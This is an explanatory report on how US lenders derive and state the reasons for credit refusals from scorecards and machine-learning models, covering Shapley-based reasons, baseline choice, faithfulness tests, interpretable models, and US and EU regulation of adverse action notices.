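Some reasons are much better clues to a mistake in a credit file than others. Someone who has never paid late will suspect an error when she reads about a recent delinquency. A sentence about the length of her credit history is a much weaker hint, because few people know how lenders measure it.

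A count of disputes filed after refusals would not show whether the reasons helped, because a refusal gives people a motive to check their files whatever the letter contains, and the offer of a free report makes checking easier. A better study would compare similar applicants, some given specific reasons and others vague ones, and count how many in each group found a real error, got it corrected and were approved when they reapplied. The Sallie Mae experiment didn't measure disputes.

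The number of errors corrected matters more than the number of disputes, because a vague letter could lead many people to challenge accurate entries, wasting their time and the bureau's.

### Deterring discrimination

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes a debate over whether the duty to give reasons discourages discrimination. An officer at one lender has argued that it does, because developers must ask themselves whether they are comfortable telling the world which variables they use. Other analysts have argued that the notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly and so have little practical value to consumers.

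Both views could be right. A lender might drop an embarrassing variable to avoid printing it in its letters, even if the people who received them learned almost nothing. But both views are opinions about the requirement rather than measurements of what lenders did.

The effect is hard to measure because variables that a lender never used don't appear in its letters. The right to reasons also took effect alongside the ban on discrimination, so either could have caused a fall in discrimination after the mid-1970s. The Federal Reserve Board exempted large business loans in 1976, but the companies covered by that exemption are a poor comparison group for people applying for a store card.

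Even in theory, embarrassment is a limited deterrent. It works best on variables that sound bad, such as spending at pawn shops. A lender wouldn't be embarrassed to print "Length of employment", although that factor could still work against women. The deterrent is also limited when a lender buys its scores, because the lender didn't choose the variables.

Making letters more helpful could weaken deterrence further. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank whose model refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that owing $50,000 less and earning $20,000 more would have led to approval. The applicant could at least try to change their debt and income, unlike their age. But this explanation hides the main reason, which might have led the applicant to challenge the decision, and makes the refusal look like the applicant's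 own responsibility.

Under US law, the bank could not leave out age if it was a principal reason. Including it makes the letter less useful as advice, but the applicant needs to know that her age counted against her more than she needs a savings target. A lender could do both by listing the principal reasons first and then, under a separate heading, the changes most likely to help.

### The case against mandated disclosure

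In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure laws regularly fail, whether they concern loans, medical treatment or online purchases. For such a law to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, businesses must present it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all of this rarely happens. People avoid difficult decisions, and when they do make them, they want less information than the law gives them.

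They also argue that disclosure can do harm. It takes attention away from more useful information, and it helps educated people most. It costs small firms more per customer than large ones. A business that has handed over the correct form may find it easier to defend unfair terms in court, and lawmakers who have required a form may feel they have dealt with the problem.

Some of this applies well to credit notices. Small lenders relied on the Board's sample form for much the same cost reasons, and the form's safe harbour can protect a lender even if the applicant learned nothing from the letter. The Sallie Mae experiment also supports the point about attention, since most people on the mailing list never looked at their scores in two years of emails.

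But Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard information meant to help people choose. A refusal letter arrives after the lender has decided, and its reasons should be specific to the applicant. That difference seems to matter. Homonoff and colleagues cite a 2017 study of credit card disclosures by Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Muggenburg, in which the only message that changed borrowers' behaviour was a warning about their own low credit scores. The critique therefore applies more strongly to letters that give generic reasons.

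By the time of their 2014 book, Ben-Shahar and Schneider wanted a presumption against all mandated disclosure. Reviewing the book in *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their evidence but thinks regulators should test each disclosure separately. One of his examples is restaurant hygiene grades. Food-borne illness fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles introduced them, but a study of San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score one year was a poor predictor of its score the next. Even an easy-to-read grade can be useless if the inspections behind it are poor. Credit reasons have a similar weakness, since the main reason Luis is given can change with the lender's choice of baseline.

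Bubb also argues that a disclosure can change behaviour without teaching people facts. After Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6 percent. Customers didn't know significantly more about calories, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when asked what had influenced their choice. Something similar may have happened at Sallie Mae, where borrowers already knew the good habits but may have cared more about them after seeing their scores.

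Others replied in The Regulatory Review's essay series *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). In *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts objected that the book blames disclosure laws for text that companies write to protect themselves, such as the iTunes terms and conditions. In credit notices, the law requires the reasons, but lenders often word them cautiously to avoid lawsuits. In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), Lauren Willis argued that the critics had missed a deeper problem. She thought the law should stop firms from using fine print to take away people's rights, and that disclosure gives people false comfort. Dana gives up no rights by receiving her letter, but its four tidy reasons could make her think the bank had considered her case more carefully than it had.

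### Readers other than the applicant

Another contributor to The Regulatory Review series questioned the assumption that disclosure works only when consumers use it themselves. The legal scholar Richard Craswell likewise distinguishes disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that push sellers to improve their products. A credit notice could have the second effect if lenders changed their criteria because examiners, lawyers or advisers might see the stated reasons.

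Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers can make disclosure effective. They argue that the few people who study the fine print are unusual, and that a business can give them a better deal without changing its terms for everyone else. They add that consumer groups can get information without a legal mandate, often from their own tests and customer feedback.

These objections are weaker for refusal letters. A consumer magazine can test a toaster, but it can't find out why a bank refused Dana unless the bank tells someone. A credit counsellor who has seen hundreds of these letters could use hers to explain that paying down her cards will probably help sooner than waiting for her accounts to age. A lawyer could use it to hold the bank to its stated reasons. Terry Fischl's letter from GMAC was of little use to him, but it gave the appeals court a written statement to judge.

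Examiners can check the reasons against the lender's own files, whether or not the applicant reads the notice. Researchers can do something similar with mortgage data, as Horowitz and colleagues did using the reasons lenders reported to the government rather than the letters. A lender could serve both groups just as well by recording its reasons without mailing them. Counsellors and lawyers depend on the letter, and they see it only if the applicant keeps it and asks for help.

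## Can reasons be drawn accurately from machine-learning models?

A lender can work out quite accurately how a machine-learning model reached an applicant's score. But this doesn't determine which factors were the principal reasons, because factors can interact in these models, and part of the score then can't be attributed to any single factor.

On a scorecard, the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. Luis Ortega got 30 points for utilisation, and would still have got 30 with a credit history ten years longer. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the non-profit drafted with a group of banks, gives the example of a recent late payment on a credit card, which may signal much less risk if the person rarely uses that card.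 A factor's effect can also change direction. People who use a moderate share of their card limits may be safer borrowers than people who use almost none or almost all.

### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose Luis applies to a second lender, whose model estimates each applicant's risk of default. The lender's baseline is an approved applicant with low utilisation, a long credit history and a default risk of 5 percent. An applicant with Luis's high utilisation but a long history would have a risk of 9 percent, and one with his short history but low utilisation would have a risk of 7 percent. Luis has both weaknesses, and his risk is 19 percent. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent.

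The two weaknesses together add 14 percentage points. Utilisation alone adds 4 and short history alone adds 2, so the other 8 arise only when both are present.

The Shapley value divides such joint effects among the factors. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the gains from a cooperative game among the players. In credit scoring, the calculation starts from the baseline, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order.

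| Order of switching | Added by high utilisation | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 19 − 9 = 10 |
| History first | 19 − 7 = 12 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **8** | **6** |

The shares of 8 and 6 add up to the full 14. For a model with n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the risk when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. Luis has two factors, so each fraction is one half.

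His letter would list utilisation first and length of history second, and he might conclude that he has to fix both, as he did with his first lender. In fact either would be enough. If he paid down his cards his risk would fall to 7 percent, and if he only had a longer history it would fall to 9 percent. The ranking doesn't reveal this, and it would stay the same if the lender moved its refusal line:

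| Lender refuses above | Fix utilisation only (risk 7%) | Fix history only (risk 9%) | What Luis needs to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approved | Approved | Either one |
| 8% | Approved | Refused | Utilisation |
| 6% | Refused | Refused | Both |

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, criticise Shapley-based methods for explaining a model's score when the applicant wants to know about the decision. They prefer counterfactual explanations, each listing only the factors that must change to reverse the decision. With a refusal line of 10 percent, Luis has two such explanations, one for each factor.

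But counterfactuals can give unusable reasons if the model behaves oddly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would get rejected applicants approved in a well-known German credit dataset. For one applicant, that change was requesting a slightly larger loan, an explanation that was faithful to the model but that no lender would want to give.

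### The Wells Fargo method

Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapted the Shapley value to credit refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their log odds of default among the model's variables. (The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of repaying.) If the model has no interactions, the order in which the variables are changed doesn't affect the result, and the method amounts to subtracting one applicant's points on each variable from another's.

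The researchers tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 card customers, using ten factors and setting the cutoff for refusal at a 25 percent risk of default. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4 percent. Length of credit history accounted for about 60 percent of the gap between this applicant and the reference, and inquiries in the past year accounted for another 31 percent.

A second applicant had a risk of 85.8 percent. Three overlapping measures of late payments accounted for 76.8 percent of the gap, and length of history for 26.5 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. The researchers then combined related factors into five groups and repeated the calculation. The share for late payments barely changed, at 75.7 percent, but the share for length of history rose to 30.2 percent, even though the model was the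 same and that factor was still on its own. So a lender that groups some factors can change the shares assigned to the others.

Grouping factors also reduces computing time. The full calculation scores every combination of the applicant's values and the reference's, which means 1,024 combinations for ten factors and about a million for twenty. The Equifax research model, with 56 factors, would require about 72 quadrillion. Lenders with large models therefore combine factors or use faster methods designed for a particular type of model.

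### From hundreds of variables to four sentences

Credit models can use anywhere from dozens to thousands of variables. According to FinRegLab, lenders usually reduce these to a short list of reasons using a table that assigns each variable to one reason. When a lender refuses an applicant, its software calculates each variable's contribution to the model's result, adds up the contributions under each reason, and prints the four or five reasons with the largest totals.

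FinRegLab illustrates this with a refused applicant whose eight most important variables fall under four reasons:

| Reason | Number of variables | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | 4 | 0.7 |
| Credit utilization too high | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 1 | 0.1 |

The four delinquency variables also had the four largest individual shares. Without grouping, a letter with four reasons would have cited late card payments four times and left out the bankruptcy.

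Grouping can also hide information, so FinRegLab warns lenders not to combine variables merely because they are correlated.

FinRegLab considers it valid to add up the shares within a group because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the sum generally differs from the share the group would get if the lender treated it as a single factor. The difference was small for late payments in the Wells Fargo example, but it could matter when two reasons are nearly tied for the last place in a letter.

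A reason is harder to word when a factor's effect changes direction. If a model treats both very low and very high card use as risky, "Credit utilization too high" would be false for an applicant who was marked down for hardly using her cards. Some lenders split such a factor in two so the letter can give the right direction. Others don't let the model learn the reversal. The law also lets a lender name the factor without giving a direction.

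Lenders can check a reason by taking a refused applicant, replacing all the variables behind that reason with those of a strong applicant, and running the model again. The estimated risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list. FinRegLab suggests also testing the reasons left out of the letter, in case one of them would have improved the score more. In Luis's case, the second lender could use this test to learn that fixing either factor would get him approved, which his letter leaves out. The law doesn't require the lender to tell him this.

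An older shortcut was to train a simple model to imitate the complex one and take the reasons from the simple model. FinRegLab says lenders should not use this method for adverse action notices, because the simple model can't accurately measure how much each variable mattered in the complex one.

### How much the comparison group matters

Shapley-based reasons need a baseline, just as scorecard reasons do. Many lenders use approved applicants, according to FinRegLab, while others use all applicants or the highest achievable score.

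The October 2026 study *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured how much this choice can change the main reason. A gradient-boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers built such models on five simulated sets of 300,000 credit records, with the variables in six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit. Each model refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. The researchers took 400 refused applicants from each set and compared each with 50 people who had only just passed.

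They picked those 50 people in two ways, at random from everyone who had narrowly passed and by how similar their records were to the refused applicant's. The most similar people were those whom the model's trees most often sorted into the same branches as the applicant. The main reason changed for 32 percent of refused applicants, and in about half of those cases it switched between late payments and revolving credit.

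Other changes mattered much less:

| What the researchers changed | Applicants whose main reason stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Used the true formula behind the simulated data instead of the fitted model | 93% |
| Built the model with different software | 94–97% |
| Compared applicants with similar near-passers instead of random ones | 68% |

So even if a lender had a nearly perfect model and calculated every share exactly, the main reason in about a third of its letters could still depend on which near-passers it chose for comparison. The exact figure may not apply to real lenders, because the researchers deliberately built interactions into the simulated data. They also tested their methods on 9,443 real home-equity credit records from FICO, but selected the comparison applicants in only one way. Those records don't include the lenders' decisions or letters.

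A faithful reason can still be misleading. One simulated applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Compared with the random near-passers, the applicant's worst factor was late payments, and the next worst was the age of the credit file. The simulation treated younger files as less risky when card use was high, so the long history did count against the applicant. But anyone who received the reason "Length of time accounts have been established" would assume that their history was too short.

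The study's title refers to a different measure, the amount by which a characteristic changes the odds of default once the lender knows everything else in the file. If learning about someone's card use raises their estimated risk from 10 to 20 percent, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. This measure can help a credit analyst, but the researchers say it does not supply reasons for a refusal. If a file records the same late payment in two variables, neither adds anything once the lender knows the other, so both get a value of zero. A letter based on those values would leave out the late payment, even if it had caused the refusal.

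### Competing tests of faithfulness

A lender that has chosen a baseline must still test whether its reasons are faithful, and the tests can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from November 2026, compares eight of them. Comprehensiveness removes the factors in the explanation and checks whether the score changes a lot, while sufficiency keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays about the same.

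The researchers describe an applicant whose high utilisation and short history together raise the log odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The table extends their example to show what each test would measure.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log odds if the applicant fixes only this factor | Rise in log odds if this is the only weakness |
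|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the letter could give only one reason, comprehensiveness would favour utilisation or short history, while sufficiency would favour late payments. If it could give two, the Wells Fargo method would pick late payments and inquiries. That letter could harm the applicant if the credit bureau had recorded their utilisation wrongly, because correcting the error would help more than fixing either stated problem, but nothing in the letter would prompt them to look for it. FinRegLab's swap test would reveal the omission if the lender also ran it on the reasons it had left out.

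Ranking factors by how much each fix would help can also mislead, by missing factors that lowered the score. Suppose a model applies a penalty to anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or a recent foreclosure, and an applicant has both. Removing just one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

The researchers conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because a list of reasons can have several meanings. It might mean that the listed factors were enough to cause the refusal, that the applicant would have done better without them, or that they account for the largest shares of the gap. Someone has to decide which meaning is intended before anyone can test whether the list is accurate.

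For adverse action notices, they recommend comparing the refused applicant with someone close to the approval line. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant, so the comparison should reflect what approval required. It should also help the applicant see where they fell short. One of the two methods in the regulator's commentary already uses people who barely passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a comparison, but the bank's researchers used a much stronger profile in their example, with a default risk of 1.6 percent, although the refusal line was 25 percent.

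This advice would rule out some poor baselines, but it leaves lenders much freedom. Both comparison groups in the simulation had only just passed, yet they produced different main reasons for 32 percent of refused applicants. The researchers also don't settle how to treat joint effects. Dividing them avoids counting the same effect twice, but looking at each fix separately may be more useful to the applicant. They ask lenders that divide joint effects to justify using the result to choose reasons.

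### Simpler models or explanations afterwards

One response to these problems is to restrict lenders to models that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations added to an opaque model can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

A common restriction in lending is monotonicity, which means a factor can push risk in only one direction. More late payments, for instance, could never improve a score. The restriction would prevent results like the one implying that the German applicant should have asked for a larger loan. McBurnett and colleagues at Equifax found that models without the restriction gave consumers nonsensical explanations in every comparison they ran, while the restricted models gave logical ones.

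The usual objection is that restrictions make models less accurate. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured the loss on five public data sets, using three popular programs for building gradient-boosted models. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Monotonicity typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2 percent on large data sets, and by about 2 to 3 percent on smaller ones with many restricted factors. For a model with an AUC of 0.780, a 0.2 percent loss would bring it to about 0.778, and a 2.9 percent loss to about 0.757.

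Restricting a model sometimes causes no loss of accuracy. In the Wells Fargo simulation, the restricted neural network did slightly better on new data than the unrestricted one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787, perhaps because the restriction kept it from learning accidental patterns. A restricted model can also keep much of machine learning's advantage over older methods. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues found that a monotone gradient-boosted model beat a traditional scorecard by 7 percent on a standard measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones.

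A stricter option is an additive model, which learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, much like a scorecard with finer steps. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a complex model to choose the most useful factors, then built a transparent model from them. On data from the online lender Lending Club, a transparent model with ten factors performed about as well as a complex one, while using 88.5 percent fewer factors.

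Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) counters that interpretable models are less accurate and that people still can't understand them without a computer. Zest AI sells machine-learning models to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but its point about clarity is fair. A model with 50 curves is easier to inspect than one with thousands of trees, but nobody could work out its scores in their head. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that a lender's decision may depend on several models, in which case making one readable doesn't explain the outcome.

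FinRegLab also argues that more flexible models may help lenders assess people with little credit history, whose risk traditional models predict poorly, and that forcing a factor to affect the score in only one direction can erase a real pattern, such as the lower risk of people with moderate card use. We can't tell from Koklev's averages whether the small losses fall mainly on such people.

For a large lender, the evidence still supports starting with monotonicity and making exceptions where the data clearly support a reversal. Monotonicity usually reduces accuracy only very slightly, and it makes the letters much less likely to be absurd. The choice may be harder for a small lender with little data.

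But monotonicity would not have helped Luis with his second lender. In that model, each of his weaknesses already raises his risk whether or not he has the other, and his letter still wouldn't tell him that fixing one would be enough. An additive model would have no joint effect for the lender to divide between the two weaknesses. The lender would still need a baseline, though, and even on his first lender's simple scorecard, the choice of baseline was enough to change Luis's main reason.

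## Who checks that the stated reasons are true?

Dana Reyes can check whether a reason in her letter matches her credit file, but not whether the bank refused her because of it. She applied for credit six times in a year, so "Too many inquiries last 12 months" will sound right to her whether or not inquiries lowered her score. To find out, she would need the scorecard, the points she received and the bank's baseline, none of which the bank sends her.

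Most false reasons would be as believable as true ones. Dana fell short on four of the five factors in her scorecard. If a software fault made the bank cite one of the five at random, the reason would still fit her file four times out of five. People who fail a credit check often have several weaknesses, so they have little cause to doubt a letter that mentions one of them.

She has a better chance of catching a mistake in her file, such as a late payment that isn't hers. But the bank's reason would still be true in that case, because the bank did count the late payment against her.

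Even this check depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that an applicant denied credit over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, so the applicant knows whose records to dispute.

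### What examiners can find

Bank examiners can see records that Dana can't. They can ask a lender for refused applications, the letters it sent and the documents describing its model, without waiting for a complaint. The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and some nonbank lenders, while other federal agencies examine smaller banks and credit unions.

The simplest check is to take a sample of refusals and compare each letter with its file. Suppose one letter in 20 gives the wrong main reason. The chance that a random sample of n letters includes at least one of these is

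1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5 percent for a single letter and about 95 percent for 60. An examiner still has to recognise the bad letter, which means working out what the right reason was. With a scorecard, she can add up the points again. With a machine-learning model, she has to find out how the lender's software chose the reasons and whether anyone tested it.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand variables. The companies had not confirmed that their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test it. The companies changed their policies and sent in reports on their testing, which the CFPB was still reviewing at the time of publication.

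The finding shows that lenders were giving people reasons without having checked the method that produced them, decades after Congress required those reasons to be specific, though it isn't evidence that any of the letters were wrong.

At some credit card lenders, the examiners also built alternatives to the lenders' scoring models, which had contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found an alternative that seemed able to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. Even accurate letters could not have revealed these alternatives, because a letter explains only the model the lender used.

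The main drawback of examinations is secrecy. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders, and it refers to them in the plural even when a finding may concern only one. Someone refused by one of these car-loan companies therefore can't know that the reasons she was given came from an untested process. The CFPB also doesn't mention any corrected letters in its published findings.

### What the CFPB has withdrawn

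The examiners' demand for testing drew on the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In it, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own methods.

In an endnote, the CFPB addressed lenders that use a separate method to explain an opaque model after the fact. It said that such explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A lender that couldn't validate them would have to stop using the model for credit decisions, no matter how well it predicted defaults. This strict position fits some methods better than others. Shapley values, for example, are calculated from the model itself rather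 than from an imitation of it.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular, its 2023 circular on the sample forms, and 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) covers guidance going back to 2011. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals may not be final, because the CFPB was still deciding which documents to keep.

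The withdrawal had little legal effect. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, points out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the documents were not regulations and did not carry the weight of law. The National Consumer Law Center, which trains and advises lawyers for consumers, explains how lawyers can still rely on the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored.

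The practical effect may be larger, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons but doesn't tell lenders to test how they pick them. The 2022 circular was the CFPB's clearest public statement that they must do so. A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law, but one that has never checked its reasons now has less to fear from continuing not to check, especially since its customers are unlikely to notice a false reason.

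### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB then changed the regulation itself. The table combines its April 22, 2026 rule, which took effect in July, with its May 1 rule on small-business lending.

| Subject | Position after the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Neutral policies with discriminatory effects | No longer a violation under Regulation B |
| Discouraging people from applying | Covers only statements, including images, and no longer other acts or practices |
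| Special-purpose credit programs | Lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies |
| Adverse action notices | Unchanged |
| Keeping records of applications | Unchanged |
| Reasons for refusing small-business loans | Lenders need not report them to the government |

The change in the first row limits what a checker can do when the stated reason is true. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a policy that looked neutral could break the law if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. So if a lender refused many women for "Length of employment", regulators could challenge the policy even though every letter was accurate. Under the new rule,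 regulators have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, for instance by choosing a neutral factor as a stand-in for sex.

The examiners' search for fairer card models also depended on the effects test. They had not accused the card lenders of intending to produce the racial gaps.

NCLC notes that people can still bring effects claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and over other kinds of credit in some states. Courts could also reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the April rule.

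The change in the last row of the table removes a way for outsiders to check lenders' stated reasons. Researchers could study mortgage refusals only because lenders had to report their reasons to the government. The CFPB says on its summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, that dropping denial reasons and several other items from the small-business data will reduce unnecessary costs. The change will also keep researchers from doing the same kind of work on business loans.

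### How hard the bank regulators are looking

Bank supervisors have also loosened some of their expectations. Burlingham, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, reports that they made their guidance on managing model risk more flexible and based it on broad principles. In a July 2026 speech, *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman, likewise described the regulators' job as giving banks the "clarity and flexibility" to innovate responsibly "within appropriate guardrails". At the same time, PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

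Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, sounded more worried in Milan on November 16, 2026. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) said this was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also said that "we need to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending."

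Most of the remarks that Reuters reported were about markets, bank runs and cyberattacks, but replicability also matters a great deal when checking refusal letters. An examiner who runs Dana's application through the model again and gets a different score can't tell whether the original reasons were right. But a speech by one governor doesn't oblige lenders to do anything, and the Board's other members may not share his concerns.

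### Taking a lender to court

An applicant who suspects that a lender gave a false reason can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. She can recover her actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages and her legal costs, and the court can order the lender to change its practices. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The $10,000 limit dates from 1974 and has since lost more than four-fifths of its value to inflation.

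A lawsuit would let Dana make the lender hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which no letter lets her do. Terry Fischl's lawyers got a GMAC employee to admit at trial how little the company's stock phrase meant. But Dana would need grounds for suspicion before she paid a lawyer, and a false reason that sounds plausible doesn't give her any.

Perhaps that is why the best-known cases are about vague or missing reasons. Exxon's letter to Ms. Carroll and GMAC's to Fischl were vague. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a car dealer checked a woman's credit, decided not to send her application to any lender, and never told her. The Seventh Circuit held that the dealer could owe her a notice. In each case the judges could see the problem from the letter or its absence, without studying how anyone had calculated a score.

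Losses from a false reason are also hard to prove. If the bank would have refused Dana anyway, the false reason may only have led her to spend some months improving the wrong part of her file. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people can sue in federal court only over a concrete harm, and that a breach of the law isn't one by itself. Someone who received an inaccurate letter and threw it away might not have a case.

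Dana can sue over a false statement in her letter's list of reasons for the decision, but probably not over one in its list of key factors behind her score. Most courts have held that, since Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 2003, only government agencies can enforce the section that requires lenders to disclose those factors.

Finally, the evidence may disappear before her deadline to sue. She has five years, but the bank generally has to keep her application for only 25 months. That was long enough when the deadline was two years, but the Dodd-Frank Act extended the deadline and the record-keeping rule did not change to match. The bank can therefore lawfully destroy the file that would show whether its reasons were true while she still has almost three years to challenge them.

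### Colorado's second look

Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including those about loans, but postponed and rewrote it before it took effect. The amended version applies from January 2027. When a company relies on automated technology in a decision that goes against someone, it must give that person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the outcome. The state attorney general writes the detailed rules and enforces the law.

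The review is the most useful part for someone who doubts the stated reason, because it requires a person to look at the case again. But that person works for the company that made the decision, and if the software gave the wrong reason, an employee who reads the same output may well repeat it.

### Europe's right to ask

American lenders must send reasons or tell applicants how to get them. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, instead gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

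In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A bureau can therefore owe people an explanation directly. In the United States, only Dana's bank has to explain its decision.

In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that the customer's finances weren't good enough. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. A complicated formula alone would not be enough, but the court suggested that an explanation of how far different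 data would have changed the result might be.

An explanation that says what would have changed the decision is easier for the recipient to test. If a bank tells Luis Ortega that he would have passed with half as much card debt, he can pay off half the debt and apply again. A second refusal would be good evidence against the bank's claim, provided the rest of his file and the bank's model hadn't changed. Nothing he does later could disprove a statement that utilisation was the principal reason for his refusal.

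The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information on those grounds must instead show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and can order the company to disclose it. An American examiner can see the model too, but she reports her findings to the lender, not to Dana.

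The EU's new consumer credit directive, which countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, gives credit applicants a similar right. If a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay, they can ask for human involvement, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them about these rights where they apply. The reviewer still works for the lender, as in Colorado, but applicants can take the explanation to an outside authority if it seems inadequate.

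Both European rights depend on people using them. A person who never asks gets no detailed explanation, and the Dun & Bradstreet case, which began with a €10 phone contract, took years to reach a ruling. Few people will be that persistent, although one ruling can change how companies treat everyone else.

### A score that people can recompute

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new credit score simple enough for people to check themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for 12 criteria, such as how long someone has lived at their current address and whether they have failed to pay debts. People can look up their data and points online for free and redo the sum.

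This would solve Dana's original problem. If she could see her points, she would know that she lost 75 for heavy card use and only 20 for recent applications. A letter that listed recent applications first would look wrong to her. She could also spot a criterion that SCHUFA had scored using the wrong date or account. Since millions of people have scores, someone would probably find a fault in the software quickly, even if only a small share of them did the arithmetic.

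Competitors can copy a published formula, and people can try to game it. A score with 12 criteria may also predict defaults less accurately than one with hundreds.

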